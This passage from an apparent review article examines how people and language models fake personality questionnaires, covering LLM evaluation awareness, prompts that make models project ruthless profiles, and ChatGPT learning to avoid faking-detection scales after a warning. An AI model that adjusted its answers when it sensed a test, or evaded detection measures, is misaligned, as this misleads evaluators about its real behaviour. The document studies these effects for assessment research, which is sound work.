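Explicit instructions had a much larger effect. Popa and colleagues told the models to project a ruthless profile for the restructuring job, or to simulate severe psychological impairment for the court. For the job, Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points in most models. The increases for the court were smaller but still substantial. The models were therefore able to choose high-trait answers, despite their weak response to the hints. The hints may have been too ambiguous, or training against harmful output may have restrained the models until they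 were given a direct order.

Explicit instructions also led to more refusals. When the prompt only described a situation, models typically failed to answer less than 2% of items. Under explicit instructions, GPT-4.1 gave no usable answer to 37 to 61% of items, especially in the court version, where Grok 4.3 also left out 8 to 21%. GPT-4.1's remaining answers showed some of the largest increases of any model, but the items it answered may not represent the rest.

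Popa and colleagues don't interpret the shifts as intentional impression management. A simpler possibility is that the model plays a character when the prompt begins by telling it that it is applying to a treatment centre. People who apply for such work may really be less callous than average. Unlike a human applicant, who is the same person in both situations, the model may be describing someone else.

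### Do models notice the test?

Faking requires some understanding that somebody is assessing the answers. Salecha and colleagues showed models five random items from the inventory and asked where they came from. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, PaLM 2 did so 55% of the time and GPT-3.5 45%. The models that recognised the survey most often tended to shift more, though the two Claude 3 models shifted by only 0.62 and 0.29 standard deviations.

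Recognising a questionnaire is also easier than recognising a test in general. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 37 open models could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random evaluation transcript as more likely to be an evaluation than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. Of the 37 models, 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, helped more than size did.

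Part of this skill was just recognising the format. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which benchmark-style formatting was no longer correlated with being an evaluation, the best score fell to 0.622 and several of the stronger models dropped to about chance. A personality inventory has a recognisable format, so a model might change its answers because of the numbered statements and the rating scale, without detecting that it is being evaluated.

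Nayan and colleagues also measured how often 35 models complied with harmful requests. Average compliance was 18.0%. It fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when the prompt said that the situation was real. Because compliance fell in both cases, the drop under a grader isn't enough to show that models behave better only for the test. Of 15 correlations between the different measures of awareness, only one was significant, a strong correlation of −0.79 between detecting evaluations and resisting the effect of framing. The other measures were only weakly related, so Nayan and colleagues don't treat evaluation awareness as a single ability.

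### What would an honest answer be?

We can call a shift between two answers faking, in the everyday sense, only if we know which answer is honest. A job applicant's answer when nothing is at stake is a reasonable stand-in for the honest one, because the applicant has a personality and little reason to hide it. For a model, researchers could use its unprompted answers, its answers when told to be honest, an assigned persona or its behaviour.

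Language models' answers look flattering even without an instruction to make an impression. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that GPT-5 averaged 4.69 on conscientiousness and 2.11 on neuroticism on a five-point inventory, compared with human averages of 3.55 and 3.04. Both differences exceed one human standard deviation. The answers could be flattery, or they could fairly describe a program that stays thorough and polite whatever the user writes. These answers also depend on how the researcher presents the test. GPT-4 scored 2.87 on neuroticism with one item per prompt and 2.02 with 20, and neither prompt included an instruction to make an impression.

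Going back to the base model, the version before a developer trains it to be helpful, doesn't help either. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found in *The Personality Illusion* that instruction-tuned models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than their base versions did. This fits the suggestion that training favours approved answers. But the base models' answers are too incoherent to serve as a true baseline. When Serapio-García and colleagues gave base models two different Big Five inventories, scores for the same trait correlated between −0.01 and 0.05.

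Psychologists usually obtain a baseline from volunteers by instructing them to answer honestly. For a model, that instruction is more text that may alter the output. Although a promise of privacy can remove an applicant's reason to fake, it can't undo whatever effect training has had on a model's answers. The private condition in the Dark Triad experiment is therefore a useful reference point, but we can't assume it reveals what the model is like.

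When researchers assign a model a persona, they can check its answers against the persona's description. Okada and colleagues did this when they compared honest and fake-good answers from nine models. But a mismatch between the answers and the description isn't evidence about the model without the persona.

Personas may change little besides questionnaire answers. Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable and then measured sycophancy by whether a model abandoned its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed. The persona greatly raised self-reported agreeableness but had a weak and inconsistent effect on sycophancy. A persona high in self-control likewise changed the self-report but not the number of cards that models turned over in a gambling task. Serapio-García and colleagues found that models' social media posts did reflect the assigned traits, but a post is much closer to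 a self-description than a gamble is.

Behaviour seems the best check on self-reports, since a model that calls itself cautious and then acts recklessly has described itself falsely, whatever its reasons. Han and colleagues compared self-reports with behaviour in 12 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama and Qwen, all of which now have newer successors. They measured risk-taking, stereotyping, sycophancy and two kinds of honesty, one of which was whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% ran in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of links ran in the expected direction.

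Critics could object that human traits may be the wrong terms for describing models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) addressed this objection by writing items about things that chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. The 25 models were recent at the start of 2026 and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Contreras also collected the models' replies to ordinary user requests, and 151 people rated a sample of these replies.

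The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at an average of only 0.09. The human ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of a panel of language models, so the low average was not because the raters saw nothing consistent. For guardedness, the tendency to be cautious and refuse ambiguous requests, the correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, though with 25 models even that estimate is uncertain.

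These mismatches show that a self-report is a poor guide to behaviour, but most of them don't show faking. A low correlation can come from errors in any direction, not just those that make a model look better. Correlations can also hide flattery, because if all 25 models exaggerated their helpfulness by the same amount, the correlation would stay the same. Measuring the exaggeration would require self-reports and behaviour on a common scale, which neither study has.

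The strongest evidence that questionnaire scores mean something comes from Serapio-García and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). They tested 18 models and found that scores were more coherent in instruction-tuned models and, among those, generally in larger ones. In GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, each the largest in its family, scores for the same trait on two inventories correlated at 0.90 on average. Correlations between different traits were about 0.5 lower, so the models were not just giving uniformly favourable answers. Scores were also consistent with those on other questionnaires, with Flan-PaLM's conscientiousness, for example, correlating at 0.74 with its scores for valuing achievement.

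All these correlations are calculated within each model, across the 1,250 prompts it was given. They show that when a prompt changes a model's answers to one questionnaire, its answers to others change in a matching way. A model that is good at playing roles would also produce this result. The correlations don't show whether differences between models reflect traits.

### Trait, bias and faking in one equation

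Meyer and colleagues examined this question with an equation for the answer x that a respondent gives to an item:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + e

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level, b is the directional response bias and e is random error. The keying, k, is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. On a five-point scale, where m is 3, a respondent's average answer will be close to

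forward-keyed items: θ + b

reverse-keyed items: 6 − θ + b

A higher trait level raises the forward average and lowers the reverse average, while a stronger bias toward agreement raises both. The two averages will therefore correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in bias.

Meyer and colleagues calculated this correlation for 20,993 people and 56 models who had answered the same 300 items.

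| Trait | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | 0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | 0.64 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | 0.81 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | 0.61 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | 0.68 |

People who agree that they worry tend to disagree that they keep their cool, but models that agree more than others with the first statement also tend to agree more with the second.

If trait and bias are unrelated, bias accounts for (1 + r) / 2 of the differences between respondents, where r is the correlation. For neuroticism this is (1 + 0.68) / 2, or 84%, in models and (1 − 0.82) / 2, or 9%, in people. Across the five traits the share is 81 to 90% in models and 9 to 16% in people.

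The panel consisted of 46 open models and ten proprietary ones, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok 4.2 from the spring of 2026. Newer models have since come out, but greater capability had not removed the problem by then. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones, and the trend was not statistically significant. The proprietary models were less biased and matched the typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but not on the other traits. Excluding five models that answered every item with the same number lowered the correlations somewhat, to between 0.55 and 0.74.

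These percentages describe differences between respondents, not how much of any single score is bias. If developers train their models toward much the same character, the models' traits will vary little, and even a moderate bias will account for most of the differences in their scores.

The equation has no term for faking. Someone who fakes conscientiousness agrees that they are always prepared and denies leaving their belongings around, just as a more conscientious person would. Faking therefore belongs next to the trait. If f is the size of the shift toward the approved end, the equation becomes

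x = m + k(θ + f − m) + b + e

with a minus sign in front of f for neuroticism. The forward average is now θ + f + b and the reverse average is 6 − θ − f + b. The usual scoring reverses the second average and takes the mean of the two, which gives θ + f. Balanced keying has removed the bias and left the faking in the score. Meyer and colleagues make the same point when they explain that social desirability would appear in their analysis as variation in the trait.

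In this invented example, three models answer a conscientiousness scale, and then each fakes by the same amount, which shifts its score by 0.8 points.

| Model | Forward, reverse averages without faking | Score | Forward, reverse averages with faking | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0, 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.8, 2.8 | 4.0 |
| B | 2.5, 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.3, 1.5 | 3.9 |
| C | 3.2, 3.2 | 3.0 | 4.0, 2.4 | 3.8 |

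All three scores have risen by more than a typical human standard deviation. But the correlation between the forward and reverse averages is 0.97 in both cases, because adding or subtracting a constant doesn't affect a correlation. Analyzing the differences between these models would reveal almost nothing but bias and would miss the faking completely.

For this reason, Meyer's and Salecha's results conflict much less than their conclusions suggest. Salecha and colleagues compared each model with itself in two conditions, which can reveal a shift common to all the models, whereas Meyer and colleagues compared models with one another, mainly in a single condition. Meyer and colleagues also gave each item in a fresh chat, the condition in which Salecha and colleagues had found the least flattering answers. In Salecha's study, GPT-4's scores in that condition were between 2.87 and 3.64, and the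 models in Meyer's panel also clustered near the midpoint.

The two studies would conflict if models faked to very different degrees on isolated items, because the differences in f would count as trait variation, of which Meyer and colleagues found little. Salecha and colleagues found that some models shifted far more than others, but only when the items appeared together. When Meyer and colleagues repeated their reliability analysis with the earlier items visible to the open models, bias still seemed to dominate. The shifts may have varied too little to outweigh it, since their standard deviation across Salecha's eight models was only about 0.2 points.

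The extra term also changes how we should read the evidence from Serapio-García and colleagues. Meyer and colleagues want researchers to recheck that study's reliability figures, because bias can make items look consistent when most are keyed the same way. But the study's main inventory was the same nearly balanced set of 300 items, on which differences in bias lower consistency. The high figures must therefore come largely from θ + f, and we can't determine from them how much is θ and how much is f.

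### A shift with or without intent

The most useful definition of "faking" for a language model is a measured shift in its answers toward the end of a scale that a situation favours, compared with its answers in a situation that doesn't favour that end. Griffith and colleagues likewise identified fakers among job applicants by the change in their scores, without needing to know what the applicants were thinking.

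Using forward- and reverse-keyed items in both conditions makes the measurement more precise. A change in bias moves the forward and reverse averages in the same direction, while a change in θ + f moves them in opposite directions. With people, researchers can usually assume that θ has stayed the same and attribute any change in θ + f to faking. With a model, they can't be sure that θ is unchanged, because a new prompt may also have changed the character the model is portraying. They can report the size of the shift, but they should be more cautious than with people about calling either answer honest.

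Intent still matters for predicting what the model will do next. A model that habitually gives approved answers to anything that looks like a questionnaire would produce much the same profile for every examiner, while one that adapts to what the examiner wants could produce a different profile for each. Researchers can distinguish the two by changing what the situation rewards. The restructuring job did this, and most of the models became more Machiavellian, which suggests they were adapting. The result doesn't show whether they were pursuing a goal or playing the part the prompt described.

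## Coaching test takers on how to answer

Participants in most faking experiments work without help, but real applicants can read advice books, pay for training or ask a chatbot. Through coaching, they can learn which traits the job calls for, which answers raise their scores on those traits, and how to avoid being flagged by a faking index, a scale or statistic meant to detect faking. For the wedding consultant's job, a coach might explain that the firm wants conscientious people and that "very accurate" is the best answer to "Am always prepared". The coach might also advise admitting to a few small faults to avoid looking too good to be true.

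### What applicants can work out without a coach

The traits an employer wants are usually the easiest thing for a test taker to work out, because job advertisements often hint at them. *Whoever you want me to be* (McGee and McGee, 2023) measured the same people's personalities with and without an incentive to misrepresent themselves. People with higher IQs scored as more extroverted when the job advertisement called for an extrovert and less extroverted when it called for an introvert. They had apparently worked out what the employer wanted and shifted their answers towards it, so a coach who only named the trait would have helped them little.

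Applicants are worse at knowing which answers score best. On most rating-format tests, the best strategy is to find the desirable end of each item and mark the most extreme answer there. But *What if applicants knew how personality tests are scored?* (König & Jansen, 2017) describes earlier interviews in which applicants expressed two beliefs that hold scores down. Some thought employers might prefer the midpoint, because extreme answers could look obstinate. Others thought the test measured consistency, so they might hesitate to fake an answer after answering a similar item honestly.

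A faking index is probably the hardest part to work out alone, since nothing in the questionnaire points it out.

### How much coaching adds to faking

König and Jansen tested what happens when applicants learn how simple the scoring is. They asked 187 Swiss management assistants to imagine applying to a large company whose job advertisement contained cues for all of the Big Five traits, and offered 50 Swiss francs to the best 5%. Everyone learned that "strongly agree" is the best answer for a desirable trait. The 93 people in the informed group also read that testers average the answers for each trait, after reversing the reverse-keyed ones. The other 94 read about other kinds of selection test. Participants completed a 60-item Big Five inventory as applicants, then answered it again honestly half an hour later.

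The researchers measured faking as the difference between each person's actual applicant score and the applicant score predicted from their honest score. The informed group faked significantly more on conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. Even so, only 12.9% of the informed group reached the maximum conscientiousness score, compared with 2.1% of the others, and nobody in either group reached the maximum on openness, extraversion or agreeableness. König and Jansen suggest that some participants may not have recognized which end of an item was desirable or may have thought faking was wrong.

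In 2010, Robie, Komar and Brown had tried more extensive coaching by video. Their 192 participants took a Big Five inventory in a faking context, with or without coaching and with or without a time limit. The time limit had no significant effect, but coaching raised scores by an average of 0.76 standard deviations. In both experiments the comparison group was also trying to look good, so these effects come on top of ordinary faking.

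| Trait | Scoring rule explained (2017), d | Video coaching (2010), d |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Extraversion | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Emotional stability | 0.15 | 0.67 |

The columns are only roughly comparable, because the 2017 figures adjust for honest answers. The video coaching raised conscientiousness scores the least, perhaps because even uncoached applicants know that employers want conscientious people.

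An advantage of 0.76 standard deviations would greatly affect hiring. Suppose half the applicants were coached, scores in both halves are normally distributed with the same spread, and the employer hires the top fifth. The coached applicants would then get about three quarters of the jobs. A simulation by Robie, Komar and Brown also suggested that coaching would change who gets selected.

The coaching raised scores by only 0.06 on an impression management scale, a common faking index that detects claims to unlikely virtue. An employer relying on the scale couldn't have told that the coached group had exaggerated so much more than the uncoached fakers. Both groups scored about equally high on it, so the coached participants didn't look honest either.

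Without coaching, people with higher cognitive ability scored higher on the impression management scale. They may have been quicker to spot the flattering answers that the scale is designed to catch. Among coached participants, ability and scale scores were not significantly related. Because the two groups had nearly the same average, coaching probably lowered the scale scores of the most able participants and raised those of the least able. On the Big Five, the researchers found no significant evidence that coaching helped people of low ability more than people of high ability.

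### Integrity tests and police selection

Employers use integrity tests to screen out applicants who are likely to steal or behave dishonestly at work. An overt test measures attitudes to dishonesty directly and often includes questions about the applicant's own thefts or drug use. According to *Integrity/Honesty Tests*, a guide from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the correct answers to such direct questions can be obvious. A covert test measures integrity indirectly, through personality items that don't reveal its purpose.

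*The Susceptibility of Overt and Covert Integrity Tests to Coaching and Faking* (Alliger, Lilienfeld and Mitchell, 1996) compared five groups given different instructions. One group was told just to take the tests and another to fake good. The other three were coached on the overt test, the covert test or both, with simple rules for answering and advice on avoiding high scores on the faking indices. Everyone took both tests and an intelligence test. Coaching raised scores on the overt test much more than faking alone did, but neither had much effect on covert test scores.

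Coaching may have helped so much on overt tests, even though the correct answers seem obvious, because uncoached fakers know which direction to move in but hold back. Someone might admit to taking a pen home from work because a complete denial seems implausible, and a simple rule would remove that hesitation. On Big Five tests, the belief that employers prefer the midpoint also makes fakers hold back. On a covert test, a rule such as "deny all dishonesty" doesn't help if the items don't mention dishonesty.

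Psychologists who later extended this research reached a different conclusion about overt tests. Coached participants scored little or no higher on either kind of integrity test than people who had only been asked to fake good, but they largely avoided endorsing the statements of unlikely virtue that serve as a faking index. Together with the 2010 experiment, this suggests that coaching sometimes raises scores without a matching rise in the index and sometimes only makes faking harder to detect.

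König and Jansen say their medium-sized effect on conscientiousness is similar to the results of two other coaching studies. In 2008, Miller and Barrett studied what König and Jansen describe as a standard training, for personality tests used in police selection. In a 2012 experiment by Sliter and Christiansen, people coached themselves with an advice book on beating personality tests. If a paragraph about scoring, a book and a training course have similar effects, much of the benefit may come from learning a few simple facts.

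Police applicants can also find such advice online. JobTestPrep, a company that offers practice tests, warns them that personality tests check for exaggeration and inconsistency, and that describing themselves as unrealistically flawless raises suspicion. This is evidence that applicants can learn about faking indices, but not that the advice helps them avoid detection.

### Coaching ChatGPT

*Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each comparing answers from 100 working adults, recruited through the online platform Prolific, with 100 runs of ChatGPT. *Faking Personality Assessment*, a white paper from the test publisher Hogrefe, describes the instructions. Both the people and ChatGPT received a job description and had to present themselves as favourably as possible for the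 job. The coaching consisted of telling them that the assessment contained tools for detecting faking.

ChatGPT had some success raising its scores on job-relevant traits, but without coaching it didn't consistently outperform the human fakers. According to Hogrefe, earlier experiments by Phillips and Robie generally found that language models outperformed people. In one of them, the models tailored their answers to the job less precisely when the researchers reset them before each item. ChatGPT's advantage over people therefore seems to depend on the trait and on how the researcher presents the test.

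Robie and colleagues assessed faking with an impression management measure and an overclaiming questionnaire, which asks respondents how familiar they are with various things, some of which don't exist. Coaching hardly lowered impression management scores for either people or ChatGPT. But it lowered ChatGPT's overclaiming bias, the tendency to claim familiarity with invented things, enough that ChatGPT no longer differed meaningfully from the human fakers.

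A possible explanation is that the overclaiming questionnaire has correct answers, and a model with broad knowledge can often tell real names from invented ones when a warning prompts it to. On an impression management item, a virtuous answer looks like what the employer wants, and a general warning about detection tools doesn't reveal which items belong to the index. More specific coaching, such as an instruction to admit to common faults, might therefore work better. The human experiments in which coaching helped people avoid being flagged by such items may have included such advice, as the one by Alliger and colleagues did.

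The prompt told ChatGPT to play an applicant. The experiments show that it could use a warning to avoid one kind of detection, but not that it looks for faking indices when a researcher gives it an ordinary inventory. The 100 runs are repeated answers from one system, not answers from 100 different applicants, so the results may not hold for other models or newer versions of ChatGPT.

The finding is more directly relevant to employers because a chatbot can also coach the applicant. Lievens and Dunlop (2025), in *Effects of applicants' use of Generative AI in personnel selection*, write that a growing number of applicants use AI for coaching in unsupervised tests. They use research on test coaching to describe three ways this could affect average scores and criterion validity, and argue that some of the effects could be positive. It is unclear how common this is. Among 5,675 applicants who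 took a pre-hire assessment in the third quarter of 2024, fewer than 3% reported using generative AI, though up to 19% reported using it in combination with resources such as search engines. Applicants may be reluctant to admit using it.

### Prompts, system prompts and training

For a language model, the closest equivalent to a human coach is the prompt. It can contain any advice that a coach might give an applicant, but most experiments have given the model a goal instead. Okada and colleagues asked models playing a persona to "give a really good impression of yourself", without explaining the scoring. In the treatment centre scenario, Popa and colleagues told models that their answers would help determine their "professional suitability and institutional fit". Like a job advertisement, this wording leaves the respondent to infer which traits matter.

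Popa and colleagues went further by explicitly telling models to project a ruthless profile, and scores moved much more. But the prompt also ordered the models to fake, so we can't tell whether the larger change came from being told which character to project or from being ordered to fake. An experimenter could separate the two by giving every model the same order to fake and adding König and Jansen's explanation of the scoring to only some of the prompts. The explanation might help models less than people, since a model may have learned the scoring rules in training.

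A system prompt is standing text that a developer or business places before the user's messages, often to set the model's character. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measured the Dark Triad in several models with no system prompt, with one that only told the model it was an AI assistant, and with one that also called it "helpful, honest, and harmless". The last prompt lowered scores on all three traits. It contains no advice about questionnaires, but "honest" and "harmless" are close to the opposites of manipulative and callous, so such advice is hardly necessary.

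*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) similarly used a preamble of adjectives, such as "thrifty" for high conscientiousness and "extravagant" for low. To check that the preamble had worked, the researchers gave the models a Big Five inventory. This check is weak because the Big Five grew out of the study of such adjectives, and answering the inventory largely means repeating the preamble in other words.

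Giving a model a character in its system prompt is more like casting an actor than coaching an applicant. If the model also behaves in character when it works for users, its new score is accurate for the model with that system prompt. If only its questionnaire answers change, the prompt has had the same effect as coaching. The persona experiments by Han and colleagues show that this can happen, since self-reports changed much more than behaviour.

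Training could also have an effect similar to coaching, which would remain even when the prompt contains no coaching. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Johannes Eichstaedt, who worked with Salecha on the experiments that varied the number of items per prompt, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* that this training helps explain models' flattering answers on personality tests. But Eichstaedt points out that nobody told the models during this training how to answer a personality survey. The idea that they learned it indirectly is an inference from their answers.

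Comparisons of models before and after instruction tuning offer some support. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that questionnaire answers became more prosocial in nearly all of 12 comparisons. A measure based on the models' generated text rose in seven and fell in five, with an average change of zero. Coaching could produce this pattern, since it changes the answers without making the respondent kinder. However, tuning also changed the generated text in a consistent way across the full range of values, so it did more than teach models to answer questionnaires. The comparisons also cover everything developers did after pretraining, so they can't isolate the effect of rewarding agreeable answers.

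Researchers have shown more directly that training can move questionnaire answers. *More Than Just Style* (2026) used a questionnaire based on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into types, including "Feeling" types who decide by personal values and "Thinking" types who decide by impersonal logic. The researchers pushed small models toward one type or the other, either by training them or with a prompt. For the three models with results for both methods, the average percentage of Feeling answers was:

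| Intended type | No guidance | After training | With a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling | 50% | 64% | 92% |
| Thinking | 50% | 37% | 6% |

The prompt had about three times the effect of training. But the trained models gave the shifted answers even without a personality prompt, so a researcher who saw only the test session would see no sign of the coaching.

*FATE-5* (2026) comes closest to literal coaching. It gives a model any chosen Big Five profile through a soft prompt, a set of learned numbers that replaces written instructions. The training uses example dialogues as well as questionnaires, with answers worked out from the scoring key to fit the profile. In a simplified example, if the target for conscientiousness is 4 on a five-point scale, the training answer is 4 for a forward-keyed item and 2 for a reverse-keyed one. The researchers added the questionnaires because dialogue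 training alone conveyed the profile too weakly. They wanted to strengthen the personality that readers perceive, not to beat a test.

Ordinary training for agreeable answers uses no scoring key and sets no target profile, so calling it coaching is still only an analogy. A proper test of the analogy would be to train two copies of the same model, reward agreeable answers in only one, and compare their questionnaire scores and behaviour.

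## Taking the same test again

Rejected applicants often apply again, and the employer may give them the same personality test. Their second score can differ from the first because they remember the items, have received advice from colleagues or websites, or have learned that they failed, which suggests that their first answers were not what the employer wanted. But they may also want to be consistent, which would keep their scores the same.

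### Practice on ability tests

Practice raises scores on cognitive ability tests. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) pooled 50 studies with 134,436 participants and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations. People gained more when they also received coaching and when they took the identical test again. A later review, *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, gives average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 for identical tests and 0.22 to 0.23 for alternate versions. If the alternate questions differ only on the surface, people often gain almost as much as on an identical test. Gains are smaller after a long interval but still noticeable after several years.

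*The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* lists three common explanations for why scores rise on a retest. Using an ability may improve it, people may learn tricks such as ruling out wrong options, and the anxiety or confusion that held them back the first time may fade. None of these applies easily to a personality inventory. The item "Am always prepared" has no correct answer to work out, so a second attempt should help mainly if the respondent has learned which answers the employer wants.

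Familiarity with the items seems to have little effect on scores by itself. In *No Initial Elevation on Personality Self-Reports in an Online Convenience Sample*, Anvari, Arslan and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned online volunteers to answer five short personality scales either twice, two weeks apart, or only on the second date. On that date, 3,329 people answered, and the two groups differed only in whether they had seen the items before. The researchers expected the retested group to describe itself as less self-conscious, more assertive and more capable, but it didn't. For self-consciousness, they could rule out a difference as large as 0.16 standard deviations. Repetition can still affect some self-reports, since people in earlier experiments reported more anxiety the first time they answered a survey than the second. The volunteers in the 2024 study, unlike job applicants, also had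 nothing to gain from a better score.

### Candidates who had failed

Hausknecht (2010), in *Candidate Persistence and Personality Test Practice Effects*, studied people who did have something to gain. Over nearly four years, 15,338 people applied for supervisory jobs at a company that ran hotels and casinos in the United States. Of these, 301 failed the tests and retook them, usually after the required six-month wait. Another 56 retook them after passing, for example because their results had expired before they got a promotion.

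Candidates took an identical personality test both times. It had 38 groups of four phrases, and in each group they chose the phrase most like them and the phrase least like them. Four of the test's eight scales made up 65% of the overall result, and two ability tests made up the rest.

| Scale | Weight in the result | Change after failing, d | Change after passing, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascendancy (taking the lead) | 15% | 0.64 | −0.05 |
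| Original thinking | 10% | 0.46 | −0.07 |
| Vigor | 20% | 0.37 | −0.02 |
| Personal relations | 20% | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Sociability | none | 0.48 | −0.05 |
| Responsibility | none | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Emotional stability | none | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Cautiousness | none | −0.27 | 0.12 |

The passing candidates mostly repeated their first profile. The failing candidates raised their scores on all four scales that counted, by an average of 0.44, while their scores on the other four hardly changed on average. Because the candidates had to choose between phrases, they couldn't easily raise every score, and lower cautiousness may have been one of the trade-offs for looking bolder.

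Real changes in personality are an unlikely explanation. The passing candidates' scores were more stable even though they waited longer between tests, an average of 20.6 months compared with 11.8 for the failing candidates. The correlation between first and second scores averaged 0.50 for the passing candidates and 0.35 for the failing ones.

Luck is a more serious alternative explanation. People who fail a first test tend to score higher on a second even if they don't change their strategy, just as newly hired high scorers tend to score lower. Faking can't raise an ability score, but the candidates who failed also gained about 0.45 on each of the two ability tests, compared with 0.15 and 0.19 for those who passed. Some of the extra gain may reflect harder preparation, but some probably occurred because bad luck on the first test didn't recur on the second.

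But luck can't easily explain the whole pattern, because it should move a group toward the average, not past it. Judging from Hausknecht's group means, all applicants together averaged about 23.0 on sociability and 25.9 on cautiousness. The failing candidates went from 21.7 to 23.5 on sociability and from 26.4 to 25.2 on cautiousness, passing the average on both. They seem to have changed their idea of the ideal supervisor.

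Hausknecht also argues that candidates targeted their weak points. On scales where a failing candidate had first scored one standard deviation below the group's average, the predicted gain averaged 0.98 standard deviations and reached 1.41. On scales where the candidate had first scored one standard deviation above it, the predicted score fell by an average of 0.42. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a general gain of 0.28 combined with a movement of 0.70 back toward the group's average would produce both averages without any targeting.

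### Applicants whose scores barely changed

By contrast, Hogan, Barrett and Hogan (2007), in *Personality measurement, faking, and employment selection*, concluded that faking is not a significant problem in real hiring. They studied 5,266 rejected applicants who applied for the same job six months later and took the same Big Five test again. No more than 5.2% improved on any scale, and scores were as likely to fall as to rise. Only three people changed on all five scales by more than measurement error would explain.

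These applicants had been rejected too, so rejection alone doesn't lead people to change their answers. Hausknecht points out that they came from outside the company and were applying for a customer service job. More than half of the hotel and casino applicants already worked for the company. These internal candidates received a three-page summary of their results, while external candidates learned only whether they had passed. Internal candidates can also ask colleagues for tips, and may care more about the result because their career depends on it. Among those who failed, the odds of trying again were 4.55 times as high for internal candidates as for external ones.

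An experiment with hospital job applicants, reported in *Retesting personality in employee selection* (Holladay, David and Johnson, 2013), supports the idea that feedback matters. Scores changed most among applicants who learned they had been rejected because of a low personality score. These applicants were also more likely to use faking strategies the second time. Scores changed less among applicants who received no feedback and among a comparison group of students with no reason to fake.

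In *Personality assessment across selection and development contexts*, Ellingson, Sackett and Connelly (2007) examined 713 people who had taken the California Psychological Inventory twice, each time either to apply for a job or for professional development. They found only limited distortion. More than half had been applicants both times, so their motive hadn't changed. According to Hausknecht, scores changed most among people who took the inventory first for development and then for selection, with an average d of 0.26. The interval between tests, which ranged from 12 days to seven years, made no difference.

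Stable scores don't show that the answers were honest. An applicant who exaggerates equally on both occasions gets the same score twice, and one who has already chosen the most flattering answers has little room to improve. A retest under the same conditions measures only additional faking after the first attempt. Griffith and colleagues found many more fakers because they compared applicants' answers with honest ones.

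### A rumour at a retailer

Landers, Sackett and Tuzinski (2011) found evidence of advice spreading among real applicants in *Retesting After Initial Failure, Coaching Rumors, and Warnings Against Faking*. Over several years, 32,311 people applied for management jobs at a national retailer and took a personality test online. Some answered every item with a 1 or a 5, a pattern the researchers called blatant extreme responding. This pattern can earn the maximum score on a rating-format test, but would earn a very low score under some other scoring methods.

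According to NeoAcademic's *Combatting Lying on Personality Tests with Interactive Warnings* (2012), up to 6% of applicants, or nearly 2,000 people, answered this way. Extreme responding became more common over time among employees seeking promotion but not among outside applicants, a trend that a simple preference for extreme answers wouldn't explain. Landers and colleagues inferred that a rumour about how to beat the test was spreading inside the company.

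Some of the internal applicants failed and took the test again. Their scores rose substantially, and they gave extreme responses more often. Hausknecht, citing an earlier manuscript of the study, reports gains of 0.72 to 1.17 standard deviations among 470 managers, larger than the gains on any scale at the hotels and casinos. Luck must have contributed here too, since these managers had failed the first time. But they gave extreme responses more often on their second attempt than the main sample did, so they hadn't just returned to normal. After failing, they had a reason to look for advice, and they got it from the rumour.

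After a year, the retailer added an interactive warning, which appeared before applicants could continue if their answers on the first page were all extreme. NeoAcademic reports that extreme responding fell by about 2%, presumably percentage points, and Landers and colleagues concluded that the warning slowed the spread of the practice. However, the retailer didn't randomly assign applicants to see the warning, so other changes could have contributed. A warned applicant could also switch from fives to fours on a few items and go on faking, so the fall in extreme responding doesn't measure how much more honest the answers became.

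### A model in a fresh session

In a new, empty chat, a language model has no memory of an earlier test, and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change while people use it. It therefore can't show an ordinary practice effect, but its scores can still vary from one run to the next.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) identifies three causes of this variation: random sampling of the output, small differences in the computer's arithmetic, and unannounced updates by the developer. Setting the temperature to zero removes only the first. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same 120 items three times at temperature zero, each item in isolation. Its score was the same all three times on 87% of the items.

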